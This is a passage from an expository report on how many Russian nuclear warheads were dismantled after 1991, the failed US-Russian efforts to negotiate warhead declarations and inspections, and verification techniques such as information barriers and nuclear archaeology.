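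The two largest plants were in closed towns in the Urals, Sverdlovsk-45 and Zlatoust-36. The others were at Arzamas-16, east of Moscow, and Penza-19, in the Volga region. The CIA told Congress in May 1992 that each of the Urals plants was several times larger than Pantex, the American plant in Texas. It also said satellite pictures indicated that Zlatoust-36 had done most of the dismantling so far. Satellites could therefore help show where warheads were being dismantled, but they could not count them.

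The main obstacle was that the plants that dismantled warheads also built new ones and rebuilt old ones. Gennady Novikov, the security specialist at Chelyabinsk-70, said in 1992 that a Soviet warhead had a guaranteed life of 10 to 15 years, so 2,000 to 3,000 left service each year and an equal number of new ones replaced them. Even an observer who counted every warhead entering the plants would record up to 3,000 dismantlements in such a year, although the arsenal had not shrunk.

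American records show how misleading a count of dismantlements can be. In 1959 the United States dismantled 2,135 warheads, more than in any earlier year, but it built 7,088, so its stockpile grew by 4,953. Dismantling a warhead also doesn't always remove it from the stockpile. Pantex disassembled 12,691 weapons in the 1980s and returned about one in six to service after evaluating them.

An observer might also have counted some Russian warheads twice, since one plant may have partly dismantled a warhead and sent the rest to another. Russian officials told the CIA that they were keeping plutonium from dismantled weapons at military sites, so a shipment from a plant to a depot could have held either plutonium or finished warheads.

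Production of new warheads seems to have fallen sharply in the 1990s. Handler calculates that the missiles Russia deployed between 1991 and 1998 needed only about 77 new strategic warheads. The evidence on tactical weapons came from a Russian general, Vitaly Yakovlev of the 12th Main Directorate, who said in June 1994 that the plants had made none since Russia's agreement with the other republics. If the plants were also rebuilding few warheads, most of those that entered never came out again. But Handler thinks the plants may still have been reworking several hundred a year.

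### What Russian officials claimed

Russian officials gave figures for how many warheads the plants could dismantle in a year and how many they had dismantled.

| Date | Source | Warheads a year | What the figure described |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1992 | Atomic ministry officials, to US senators | More than 1,000 | Work since 1985 |
| By May 1992 | Head of the dismantlement effort | 4,000 | Capacity with existing staff |
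| By 1993 | General Sergei Zelentsov | Up to 8,000 | Capacity without new production |
| April 1993 | Viktor Mikhailov | 3,000 | Work in 1992 |
| March 1994 | Russian officials, according to the Pentagon | 2,000–3,000 | Recent work |
| September 1997 | Lev Ryabev, deputy atomic energy minister | Well over 2,000 | Current work |
| July 1998 | Ryabev | Several hundred | Current work under agreements |

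The lower capacity figures are plausible. A retired worker from Arzamas-16 recalled that his shop assembled about 30 weapons a month in the early 1960s. If each of the four plants could take weapons apart at that pace, together they could dismantle 1,440 a year. Handler thinks 1,500 or even 2,000 a year was feasible. The CIA found the claim of 4,000 a year credible but doubted that Russia would dismantle that many, because of storage limits and safety.

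Mikhailov's figures for completed work are inconsistent. In April 1993 he said that Russia had dismantled about 13,000 warheads in "six odd years", at an average of 3,000 a year, but 13,000 over a little more than six years is about 2,100 a year. Yakovlev was vaguer in 1994, saying that the United States eliminated around 2,000 warheads a year and that Russia's rate was no lower. The American average from 1991 to 1995 was about 1,440, so Russia could have matched it while dismantling fewer than 2,000 a year.

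The claims about Ukraine's tactical warheads should have been easier to check, because they concerned a limited group. In May 1996 General Yevgeny Maslin, head of the 12th Main Directorate, said that Russia had eliminated 2,000 of them. The following month he said that Ukraine had started with about 2,000, which would mean that Russia had eliminated them all. But in December 1997 a press report, which also quoted the head of Ukraine's verification centre, said that some had yet to be dismantled.

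Ryabev's two statements are the hardest to reconcile, though the work may have slowed. In February 1998 Mikhailov said that the plants were keeping to their plan and would soon need to start on the warheads covered by START II, and that two of the four plants would close by 2000, so Russia could have been running out of tactical warheads to dismantle. But in late 1996 General Igor Valynkin had told a parliamentary hearing that more than 2,000 weapons past their service lives were in storage. He expected this backlog to grow several-fold at the current rate, so a shortage of work less than two years later would be surprising.

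Ryabev may instead have been counting different things. In 1998 he was speaking of warheads that Russia was dismantling because of agreements made at the end of the Cold War. His figure for 1997 may have included old warheads that Russia was replacing with new ones. If other officials had also included replacements, much of the gap between the Russian and American rates would disappear, because dismantling 3,000 warheads and building 2,000 reduces the arsenal by only 1,000. Russia would then still have been building warheads in large numbers, contrary to what Yakovlev said about tactical weapons. The production records could settle this, but Russia had not released them.

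### What American agencies could see

American estimates relied heavily on conversations with Russians. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who attended the talks on the presidential pledges, heard the claim that the plants could dismantle 4,000 warheads a year. He told Congress in May 1992 that his impression was that the real number was 1,000 to 1,500. The following February the CIA's Lawrence Gershwin put the rate at "something under 2,000". In March 1994 Ashton Carter of the Pentagon said it was a couple of thousand and described the American understanding as "pretty good".

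In October 1994 the Pentagon estimated that Russia had dismantled at least 5,000 warheads since 1991. It was less confident the following spring, when it told Congress in written answers that national technical means could provide "no precise data" on the direction and rate of Russian dismantlement. It now thought that Russia could have dismantled 2,700 to 5,200 warheads by early 1995, so its minimum from October was close to the new maximum. The Pentagon based the new range partly on the assumption that Russia meant to reach its reduction goals by 2003. It added that Russian remarks about delays in the removals from Ukraine might mean that as few as 1,500 tactical weapons had been dismantled.

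The Energy Department sounded more certain about the warheads' movements that spring. In May 1995 Kenneth Baker, one of its officials, told senators that the department had "high levels of confidence" that Russia was moving warheads to the plants and removing their fissile material. He said this suggested a "significant" rate of dismantlement, but gave no number. Neither department claimed to have counted the warheads.

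The containers gave another way to estimate the total. A 1994 draft report to Russia's Security Council put the number of fissile-material containers stored at Tomsk-7, a plutonium complex in Siberia, at 23,000. At three or four containers per warhead, these would hold the material from about 5,800 to 7,700 warheads, or more if many were small tactical weapons that needed only one container. This estimate and American purchases of diluted weapons uranium, equivalent to roughly 1,200 to 1,600 warheads by the end of 1997, support the view that Russia had dismantled thousands of warheads. But some of the material may have come from warheads that the Soviet Union took apart in the 1980s, so neither figure gives a rate for the 1990s.

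### Handler's calculation

Nobody outside Russia could count the warheads its plants were dismantling, so in 1999 Handler asked how fast the plants would have needed to work to keep the warhead stores from overflowing. He treated the stores as a barrel, with withdrawn warheads flowing in and dismantled ones flowing out. He first worked out how many warheads would have needed storage space by the end of 1998 if Russia had dismantled none.

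| Step | Warheads |
|---|---|
| Whole arsenal in 1991–92 | 30,000–32,000 |
| Subtract strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus | 3,311 |
| Subtract warheads deployed on missiles in Russia | 7,082 |
| Already in Russian stores | 19,600–21,600 |
| Add strategic warheads that entered the stores by 1998 | 5,303 |
| Needing storage by the end of 1998 | 24,900–26,900 |

The 5,303 figure is the number of strategic warheads that came back from the three republics, plus a net 2,073 from missiles and bombers in Russia, minus 81 that Russia redeployed on missiles from Belarus.

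Subtracting the capacity of the stores (10,030 to 17,700 warheads) gives the number Russia had to dismantle. Handler spread that number over the eight years from 1991 to 1998.

| Needing storage | Storage capacity | Dismantlements required | Required per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,900 | 17,700 | 7,200 | 900 |
| 26,900 | 17,700 | 9,200 | 1,150 |
| 24,900 | 10,030 | 14,870 | 1,859 |
| 26,900 | 10,030 | 16,870 | 2,109 |

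Storage capacity has the largest effect on the result. Using the low capacity estimate instead of the high one raises the required rate by about 960 warheads a year, while using the high stockpile estimate instead of the low one raises it by only 250. Handler leaned towards the low end of the capacity range, which points to the higher rates.

The starting stockpile matters less only because Handler allowed it a range of 2,000 warheads. With the CIA's range of 30,000 plus or minus 5,000, Russia would have had to dismantle about 280 warheads a year if it started with 25,000 and had the larger capacity, and nearly 2,500 a year if it started with 35,000 and had the smaller one. Each error of 1,000 in the starting stockpile changes the required rate by 125 a year. Handler adopted his starting range "with some discomfort" because there was little or no hard data behind it, and the estimates that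 seemed to support it might be based on one another.

Assuming eight years of work also lowers the required rate. Soviet and Russian officers had said that large-scale dismantling of the withdrawn weapons would not begin until mid-1992. If Russia had to do all the work between then and the end of 1998, the required rate rises to about 1,100 to 2,600 warheads a year.

All these figures are rates that Russia needed to reach to avoid overcrowding its stores. They would be evidence of how fast it actually dismantled warheads only if outsiders knew that the stores were not overcrowded, and there were several reports that they were. Besides the Russian estimates that in 1992 rear-area stores were up to twice as full as intended, *Izvestia* reported in 1994 that two missile bases in Kazakhstan held twice as many warheads as safety rules allowed.

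Valynkin's complaint in late 1996 that missed dismantlement plans were overloading the stores suggests that Russia had fallen short of the rate it needed. It doesn't show whether that rate was 900 or 2,100, and some depots could have been overloaded while others had room. Overcrowding also weakens the calculation, because if every store had been filled to about one and a half times the larger capacity, they could have held all 26,900 warheads without Russia dismantling any. An outsider who learned that the warheads all fitted could conclude that Russia had destroyed some only if he also knew that the military respected the limits.

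### The Pentagon's 25,000

In November 1997 the Pentagon reported that Russia had 25,000 warheads as of that January, down "more than 5,000" since a major elimination programme began in 1992, or only about 1,000 a year. If Russia had started with 30,000, it would have had about 20,000 left after five years of dismantling 2,000 a year, as its officials said it was doing, and 15,000 at Mikhailov's figure of 3,000 a year. The Pentagon blamed Russia's economy for slowing the work and thought that many retired warheads were still waiting to be dismantled.

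Mikhailov said in the spring of 1997 that Russia had scrapped half of its arsenal, but the reports of his remarks do not say which year's arsenal he meant. If he meant the 30,000 or so warheads of 1992, Russia had been dismantling close to 3,000 a year. If he meant the 45,000 warheads he reportedly said existed in 1986, the average since then was about 2,000 a year.

The Pentagon's figure cannot disprove the Russian claims, because the starting stockpile was so uncertain. If Russia had started with 35,000 warheads, the top of the CIA's range, and dismantled 2,000 a year, it would also have had 25,000 left. In June 1996, the State Department had given the same total of roughly 25,000 but attributed it to dismantling about 2,000 warheads a year, twice the Pentagon's rate.

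The Pentagon's account differed more clearly from Russia's on the type of warhead destroyed. The Pentagon judged that most of the warheads eliminated by then were strategic. If the total was a little over 5,000, Russia could have eliminated no more than about 2,500 tactical warheads. Five months later, Russian diplomats made claims that implied several times that number.

### The tactical pledges after 1998

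At a meeting with NATO ambassadors in April 1998, the Russians said they had destroyed 80 per cent of the tactical warheads they had promised to eliminate and would finish by 2000. They also gave shares for particular categories, which the table applies to Arbatov's and the NRDC's estimates of the 1991 stockpile. Accounts of the meeting give no share for aircraft bombs, so the table uses Maslin's May 1996 statement that Russia had eliminated half.

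| Category | Share pledged | Share reported destroyed | Number on Arbatov's estimate | Number on NRDC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, tactical missiles, land mines | All | 80% | 5,360 | 3,840 |
| Air-defence missiles | Half | Half | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| Naval weapons | A third | A third | 1,670 | 1,130 |
| Tactical aircraft bombs | Half | Half | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 12,030 | 8,370 |

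Handler likewise estimated that 8,000 to 12,000 tactical warheads were eliminated, or 1,300 to 2,000 a year over six years. The same percentages can therefore fit totals that differ by more than 3,600 warheads, and both totals are far above the roughly 2,500 possible under the Pentagon's account.

The percentages do not fully agree. On either estimate of the 1991 stockpile, the categories in the table add up to about 90 per cent of what Russia had pledged. The total would match the 80 per cent that Russia gave NATO only if Russia had destroyed between 55 and 62 per cent of the bombs it had promised to eliminate, but then Maslin would have been wrong two years earlier when he said that half of all the bombs were gone. Russia also told NATO that it had destroyed *all* its warheads for missile defence, yet in 2012 Sutyagin still assigned 68 nuclear warheads to the interceptors around Moscow.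 Russia may have meant all the missile-defence warheads scheduled for elimination.

In March 1997 Franklin Miller of the Pentagon told senators that his department did not expect Russia to complete the pledges by the 2000 deadline. According to Ukraine, monitoring of its own tactical warheads continued until 2001, so Russia probably missed the deadline for at least some of them. A Russian official later claimed that the tactical stockpile had shrunk by 75 per cent. That would exceed the pledged cuts, which amount to about 62 per cent of the 1991 total on both Arbatov's and the NRDC's figures.

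Woolf (2004), in *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, noted that some analysts thought Russia had backed away from its 1991 commitments. She gave a range of 3,000 to 8,000 remaining tactical warheads. If Russia had fulfilled the pledges exactly and changed nothing else, it would have had about 5,700 left by the NRDC's estimate and 8,300 by Arbatov's. Woolf's range was too wide to show whether Russia had fulfilled them.

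Compliance with the pledges is also hard to judge because they were never legally binding. The U.S. Department of State's annual report to Congress, *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020), still had a chapter on the initiatives. In it, the department describes a state that breaks a political promise as "not adhering" to it and uses "violation" only for breaking a treaty. The April 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), has no such chapter. The omission doesn't mean the department found that Russia has kept the pledges, since some of its findings appear only in classified annexes.

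More recent American statements are about how many tactical warheads Russia has now. According to the Congressional Research Service, a State Department report in 2026 found no sign yet of a large-scale increase. That February, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, nevertheless called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. If Russia has no more than 2,000, the latest American figure, its stockpile is well below the total that the pledges would have left. Russia could still have broken the pledges by keeping even a few warheads for tactical missiles, because Gorbachev promised to destroy all of them.

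The Federation of American Scientists (2025) estimated that Russia had nearly 5,460 warheads of all kinds in May 2025, including retired ones. If it had 30,000 in early 1992, the arsenal has shrunk by an average of about 740 a year. Russia could have reached this level by dismantling 3,000 a year for eight years and then almost stopping, or by dismantling about 750 a year for 33 years. A government that assumed the wrong pace at the start of 1998 would have misjudged the number of intact Russian warheads by about 13,500.

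## Negotiating warhead declarations and inspections with Russia

Much of the uncertainty about Russia's warheads goes back to a choice the United States made in 1991. Bush invited Moscow to withdraw and destroy tactical weapons, but he did not ask how many it had or propose monitoring. American and Russian negotiators later tried several times to add declarations and monitoring, but none of these attempts gave the United States a declared total of Russian warheads or the right to watch one being dismantled.

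### Why Washington did not ask

Bush announced his initiative five weeks after the failed coup in Moscow. Robert Gallucci, an assistant secretary of state, explained the reasoning at a hearing on 4 August 1992, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Military Implications of START I and START II* (1992). He said tactical weapons were the most likely to be lost or seized because they were small and easy to move. The administration therefore wanted Russia to disable them quickly and gather them at sites it could guard. Gallucci feared negotiating a monitoring system would slow the dismantling.

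The fear that negotiations would take too long was reasonable. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the committee, thought formal negotiations would have needed a couple of years to win the cooperation that American aid had already secured. Two years of talks beginning in September 1991 would have ended in the autumn of 1993, when Ukraine was bargaining hard over its strategic warheads. If the tactical warheads had still been there, Ukraine could have bargained over those too. The need for speed explains why Bush did not make the withdrawals wait for an agreement, but American diplomats could have negotiated inspections while trains were carrying the warheads to Russia.

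They had other reasons not to, some of which concerned America's own weapons. Douglas Graham, a Pentagon official, told the senators that the United States planned to move warheads from its older Trident I missiles to the newer Trident II. It had no working capacity to make new ones, so a treaty requiring both sides to destroy the warheads they removed would have left it short of warheads. The Energy Department was still studying whether foreign inspectors could enter American plants without breaching the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which protects weapon designs. Robert Barker, who had just left the Pentagon, called an automatic demand for reciprocity "old think" and saw no reason to spend money on Russian inspections of American sites when the worry was the security of Russian ones.

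The officials also doubted that inspections would work. Graham said the United States could not verify a limit on warheads, even with inspections intrusive enough to expose American secrets, because it was unsure how many warheads the Soviet Union had made or how many sites produced and stored them. Barker pointed out that a five-inch nuclear artillery shell is about the size of a large fire extinguisher. Gallucci wrote that the two countries could probably devise acceptable ways to monitor declared weapons, but that no measures they would both accept could ensure that they had declared everything.

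Gallucci also argued that American involvement was unnecessary because the former Soviet republics were already policing one another. He cited Ukraine's agreements with Russia on monitoring the destruction of its warheads, which he said appeared "by all accounts" to be working smoothly. That assessment was too favorable, given how little Russia had told Ukraine about the withdrawal.

### The case for asking

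Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had run a joint project with Soviet scientists on verifying dismantlement, argued the opposite at the same hearing. He doubted that the United States knew the size of the Russian stockpile to within 10,000 warheads. He said declarations backed by production records would narrow the uncertainty, but admitted that physical evidence alone could never rule out about 1,000 hidden warheads.

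Senator Connie Mack asked why anyone should take such trouble if hundreds of warheads might still be missing. Von Hippel replied with the example of Soviet chemical weapons. Moscow had eventually declared a stockpile about a quarter the size of the American estimate, and intelligence agencies had quickly accepted the figure. Barker answered that the estimate had changed without anyone counting the weapons.

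The two men agreed that inspectors could never rule out a hidden stock, but differed over whether an imperfect count was worth having. In 1992 it probably was, because reducing the uncertainty to 1,000 warheads would have shown which end of the CIA's range, 25,000 to 35,000, was closer to the truth. Barker's objection would be much stronger against a treaty that limited each country to a few hundred warheads, because 1,000 hidden warheads would outnumber the legal arsenal.

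On 12 February 1992 Russian Foreign Minister Andrei Kozyrev suggested that the nuclear powers might exchange data on the number and types of their weapons, their fissile material, and their storage and elimination sites. Von Hippel told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the United States had not responded. Barker said he had no personal knowledge of a formal proposal.

Kozyrev said only that "we may consider" such an exchange, and he wanted all the nuclear powers to take part, so Britain, France and China would have had to agree too. He did not offer to admit inspectors. According to Barker, Russian officials had refused American help with dismantling because they did not want Americans in the plants. Still, even an unchecked Russian total would have given American analysts a figure to test against their own evidence. Washington did not take up the offer, so nobody learned whether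 the Russian military would have released the numbers.

Barker and von Hippel also disagreed about whether Russia wanted inspections to be reciprocal. In von Hippel's unofficial workshops, Russian officials had said they could not open their warhead complex beyond a certain point unless the Americans did the same. Von Hippel guessed that one-sided access had gone about a tenth as far as reciprocal access could. Barker suspected that the demand had started with American campaigners. He recalled that when government talks began in January 1992, the Russians announced that they would not sell their sovereignty for $400 million, the amount of aid Congress had approved. Von Hippel said they were objecting to the one-sided verification that Congress had attached to the aid.

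A later episode supports von Hippel. Cochran and Paine (1993) report in *Nuclear Warhead Destruction*, a briefing paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, that Defense Secretary Les Aspin suggested a joint programme to lock warheads in secure storage when he visited Ukraine in June 1993. He dropped the idea after Russians complained that it focused on land-based weapons and was not reciprocal.

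Cochran and Paine put most of the blame for the lack of verification on Washington, where officials who had long insisted on inspecting Soviet forces "suddenly reversed field". Cochran and Paine expected the uncertainty to hinder disarmament. If the United States did not know how many warheads Russia had kept, its military could argue that further cuts were imprudent, and Russia would respond by keeping a large reserve. They noted that in November 1993 the two countries were not exchanging even unverified figures for the warheads they had retired, dismantled or kept in reserve.

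### The Senate's condition on START I

Congress had already tried to get some verification through its aid programme, known as Nunn-Lugar after its two sponsors. Before spending the money, the president had to certify that Russia was committed to facilitating American verification of weapons destruction. Deputy Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger gave that certification on 8 April 1992. Russia was keeping Americans out of its dismantlement plants, so the certification can have meant little more than general goodwill.

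Senator Joseph Biden proposed a broader requirement that summer, when the Senate was considering START I. The version approved by the Foreign Relations Committee said the president "shall seek an appropriate arrangement" in connection with any further strategic arms agreement to monitor the number of stockpiled nuclear weapons in the treaty countries and the location and inventory of plants that could produce or process significant amounts of fissile material. The arrangement was to include reciprocal inspections and data exchanges.

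The administration objected that the condition might delay START II, whose outline Bush and Yeltsin had agreed on in June. Gallucci also did not want the United States to propose inspections that it would refuse at home. Barker said he might have suspected a plan to block all further reductions if he had not known who was sponsoring the condition.

The Senate nevertheless attached the condition when it approved START I by 93 votes to 6 on 1 October 1992 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress*, 1992). The condition made warhead monitoring an official American aim, but no treaty depended on it. Because the condition used the word "seek", a president could comply by making an offer that Russia turned down. Von Hippel had pointed to that word when he assured senators that the condition would not hold up START II. Bush and Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, and Cochran and Paine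 observed that it limited warheads in reserve no more than START I had.

### The talks of 1994 and 1995

The Clinton administration sought an agreement with Russia on warhead declarations and inspections. In January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin endorsed the aim of making nuclear reductions more transparent and harder to reverse, and in September they agreed to exchange detailed information on their stockpiles. A joint working group on safeguards, transparency and irreversibility discussed the details. But SIPRI reported that the two governments failed in 1994 to agree on a dismantlement regime with reciprocal inspections.

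The presidents set out what they still hoped to achieve on 10 May 1995. The text is in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility of the Process of Reducing Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They undertook to negotiate the following:

- **Data.** A regular exchange of detailed information on total stockpiles of warheads and fissile material.
- **Monitoring.** Reciprocal monitoring of stores holding fissile material that had come out of warheads and that the owner had declared to be more than it needed.
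- **Other measures.** Further cooperation, as necessary, to increase confidence in the declarations of fissile material.

The first item would have been the baseline declaration missing since 1991, but the presidents proposed no specific way to check the warhead totals. The monitoring applied to material after dismantlement, and the other measures also concerned material. Inspections of warhead stores and dismantlement plants could come only under "further measures" that the two countries would examine later.

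In the mid-1990s, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended a more complete sequence. Each country would declare its total stocks of weapons and fissile material, and the two would work together to confirm and clarify the figures. They would then monitor reductions in those stocks, including the dismantling of warheads. Because the declarations came first, inspectors would have a total from which to subtract each dismantled warhead.

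The 1995 talks stalled because the two countries first needed a legal agreement to protect the stockpile data they would exchange, which both treated as secret. The presidents' statement ruled out any exchange "until the respective arrangements enter into force". This was a sensible precaution, but it kept either side from building confidence by releasing an old or partial figure in the meantime. The negotiations lapsed before the end of the year, and the two countries never exchanged the data.

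### Access to the Mayak store

The United States had more direct influence over a storage site it was helping to pay for. Russia said it lacked room for the plutonium and uranium removed from its warheads, and the two countries planned a building to hold 50,000 containers at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals. In 1992 a representative of the Russian General Staff told American officials that they should have access to any such site they funded. The 1995 statement tied progress on reciprocal monitoring to progress at Mayak.

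Construction of the storage building was slow. By early 1999, Handler reports, officials expected its first half to open between late 1999 and 2002. He also thought Russia would be reluctant to put all its weapons material under American monitoring there, because material placed in the building could not be taken out again for use in weapons. Russia had declared only 50 tons of plutonium surplus, the same amount as the United States. At 4 kilograms per container, that would fill 12,500 containers, a quarter of the planned space. Russia completed a smaller building in 2003, but the two governments had still not agreed on how Americans would measure what went into it.

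Full access to Mayak would have answered only part of the question. Russia proposed to store the plutonium as solid 2-kilogram spheres, two to a container. An inspector could weigh the spheres but could not tell how many warheads the plutonium came from, or whether it had ever been in one. American officials had the same problem when they arranged to buy 500 tons of Russian weapons uranium. According to Cochran and Paine, the officials first meant to confirm that the uranium came from dismantled warheads, but by late 1993 they had quietly settled for confirming that it was highly enriched.

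### Helsinki and the warheads in reserve

Clinton and Yeltsin discussed the warheads themselves again at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997. They agreed that a future START III treaty should include measures to make each side's inventory and destruction of strategic warheads transparent to the other. No earlier strategic arms treaty had covered either. The two presidents left tactical weapons for separate discussion.

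Formal negotiations on START III were to begin only after START II entered into force, which never happened. The US Senate approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament followed in April 2000, but attached conditions linked to the survival of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Russia declared START II void on 14 June 2002, according to NTI's *START II*, one day after the United States withdrew from the missile-defence treaty. The warhead measures agreed at Helsinki were therefore lost because of a dispute over missile defences.

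The negotiations might have failed anyway, because the two governments wanted different warheads destroyed. In 1994 the United States decided to keep a reserve, or "hedge", of strategic warheads that it could put back on its missiles and bombers. Cochran and Paine estimated that by 2000 it could have about 5,800 warheads in inactive reserve, in addition to 5,100 in its operational force. *U.S. Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency*, a paper on the obstacles to an agreement, describes the verified elimination of this hedge as Moscow's aim. A workshop of American and Russian experts, summarised on armscontrol.ru, identified the hedge and both countries' tactical warheads as questions that governments had to resolve before they could complete any meaningful regime. Trading American reserve warheads for Russian tactical ones would have been an obvious bargain, but each military would have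 had to give up the weapons it had taken most care to keep outside the treaties.

Military officers made more progress by inviting one another to visit. General Habiger toured Russian stores in 1997 and 1998 as part of a reciprocal exchange he had started. In April 1997 he took the commander of Russia's missile forces into a warhead store at an air force base in Wyoming, and in March 1998 he showed Russian generals American stores for submarine, bomber and tactical weapons. Handler wanted the two countries to extend these visits until officers were informally inspecting all the military stores on both sides. The visits showed that reciprocity could work without a treaty, although the officers compared security arrangements and did not count warheads.

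### Confirming that a closed container holds a warhead

Any agreement on destroying warheads also needs a way to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. Suppose a Russian officer shows an American inspector a sealed container and says it holds a warhead. The inspector can't open it, because the parts would show him how the weapon works. He can't take a full radiation measurement either. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at energies that identify each isotope, and a detailed record of them could reveal how much material the warhead contains and how it is arranged. But without any measurement, he can't tell whether the container holds a warhead or scrap metal.

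Engineers keep the measurements secret by sending the detectors' readings to a computer in a closed cabinet, which shows the people in the room only a green or red light. The cabinet and the rules for using it are called an information barrier.

The computer can determine which light to show in two ways. With *attribute* measurement, the two governments first agree on a few properties the object should have, such as containing plutonium, the plutonium being weapon-grade (less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239), and its mass being above some minimum. The gamma rays give the ratio of the two isotopes. A neutron counter then measures the plutonium-240, whose atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons at a known rate. If the counter finds 0.24 kilograms of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, the container also holds 0.24 ÷ 0.06 = 4 kilograms of plutonium-239. If the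 agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, the light turns green, and the inspector learns only that the mass is above 2 kilograms.

A plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium would pass the same test, so Russia could have kept a warhead and presented spare plutonium instead. The method also works poorly on weapons that rely on highly enriched uranium, which emits few neutrons and mostly low-energy gamma rays that a casing can absorb.

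*Template* measurement is harder to fool. The machine records the radiation pattern of one genuine warhead and compares every later container of that type with it. A lump of plutonium would normally fail, because a warhead's shape and other materials alter the pattern. Finding a reference warhead that both sides trust is difficult. Inspectors could choose one from a missile on alert, where a government is unlikely to keep a dummy, but they have no such assurance about an artillery shell that has spent years in a depot. They also need a template for each type of warhead, and because the templates are secret, the two countries have to lock them up jointly between inspections.

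Each side also has to trust the cabinet. The host worries that it contains a hidden recorder, and the inspector worries that someone has programmed it to show green every time. One solution is to build several identical cabinets and let the inspector pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. The two sides can also test the cabinet on objects whose contents they both know.

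Once a container has passed inspection, inspectors seal and tag it so that they can recognise it at the dismantlement plant. Von Hippel told the Senate Armed Services Committee that inspectors could verify dismantlement without watching it. They could check the seals as the containers arrived, place the recovered material under safeguards, and check the empty hall between batches for remaining warheads.

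Inspectors can rely less on radiation measurements if they know where a warhead came from. In a 1991 report that von Hippel gave the committee, his project recommended that inspectors watch soldiers load the warheads into containers and apply the seals at the deployment sites. For Soviet tactical weapons, it was largely too late to do this by the time of the hearing, because the army had already moved them out of every republic except Russia.

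The most sustained official work on this problem was the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in September 1996. The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, was to verify weapons material that the two countries no longer needed, including material whose shape was still secret. The information barrier was essential because IAEA inspectors include citizens of countries without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help such countries build them. The participants chose the attribute method, developed prototype equipment and drafted a model agreement. They declared the work complete in September 2002, but neither Russia nor the United States then placed material under the new system.

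The three parties had shown that the measurement problem could probably be solved for plutonium. They had not tried to count warheads, and each country would have decided for itself what material to submit, so even the best measuring equipment could have tested only the containers that the host presented.

### Two problems of timing

By the late 1990s, delay had itself become an obstacle, which Handler blamed on a lack of presidential attention and the approaching elections in the United States and Russia. He thought that a full warhead-monitoring regime could not begin before 2001 or 2002, and that the wait would create different problems depending on how fast Russia worked in the meantime.

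If Russia was dismantling 2,000 warheads a year or more, most of those due for destruction would be gone before inspectors arrived. Handler estimated that about 22,600 withdrawn warheads had become available for dismantling between the start of the decade and 1998. At 2,000 a year from 1991, Russia would have dismantled 22,000 by the end of 2001. Inspectors can't verify a warhead's destruction after the fact. They can measure the leftover plutonium, but they can't work out from that how many warheads it came from. Handler thought the two countries might then need intrusive controls on their fissile material instead, which would also be hard to negotiate.

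If Russia was dismantling only 1,000 warheads a year, more than 11,000 would still be awaiting dismantlement at the end of 2001. The United States might have finished most of its own dismantlement by then. Its Pantex plant disposed of 1,556 warheads in 1993 and only 498 in 1997. Russia would then have to let Americans watch it destroy thousands of warheads in return for watching them destroy a few hundred, and Handler expected it to refuse.

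The 1991 report from von Hippel's project had warned that negotiating verified dismantlement and building the facilities might take several years, perhaps a decade. It recommended sealing and tagging retired warheads at once and leaving the other steps for later. This would have preserved evidence only for warheads that Russia left intact until inspectors were ready. American officials wanted the warheads destroyed as soon as possible, so they would have had to decide how many should wait for verification.

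### After New START

None of the treaties that entered into force provided a way to verify Russia's total number of warheads. New START, the last of them, let inspectors choose a missile and count the covered warheads on it, but gave them no right to count warheads in storage. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

New START expired in February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Axios reported on 5 February that, after overnight talks, the two countries might keep observing the treaty's main limits. The report did not say whether they would restore any verification, and neither president had approved the arrangement.

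Those limits applied only to deployed strategic weapons. By the Federation's 2026 estimate, about two-thirds of Russia's warheads are tactical, in storage or retired, so they would not be counted even if both governments kept to the old limits and let inspectors return.

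## Reconstructing an inventory from production records

A country that never declared its warheads could still state how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has made, and inspectors could compare that statement with what remains of the production plants. Fetter's *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993) proposed ways to do this. Inspectors would first check that operating records, such as a reactor's fuel loading, power and coolant temperatures, agreed with one another and with separate records of mining, fuel fabrication and electricity use.

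Records alone would not be enough, because people who knew a plant well could invent a consistent false history for it. Experts can often check the authenticity of old paper records by examining their fibres, ink and signatures, but an owner can alter computer files without leaving a trace. Fetter therefore looked for evidence in the plants themselves.

### Traces in reactors

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, at a rate of about one gram a day for each megawatt of power. Some neutrons instead hit permanent parts of the core and make a few atoms there radioactive. If these atoms decay slowly enough, they accumulate over the reactor's life, and their concentration shows how many neutrons have passed through that spot. Fetter found ten suitable isotopes and recommended calcium-41 and nickel-59 for graphite cores, and nickel-59 and nickel-63 for steel parts.

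For moderate exposures the calculation is simple:

calcium-41 atoms ÷ calcium-40 atoms ≈ σ × Φ

Here σ is the likelihood that a calcium-40 atom captures a neutron, expressed as an area (0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre. If a graphite sample has 4.1 atoms of calcium-41 for every 1,000 of calcium-40, then Φ = 0.0041 ÷ (0.41 × 10⁻²⁴) = 10²² neutrons per square centimetre. Fetter's figures imply that a graphite reactor reaches roughly this exposure after running at half capacity for 40 years, and about a hundredth of it after a single production cycle. Such a sample would be hard to reconcile with an owner's claim to have run the reactor only briefly.

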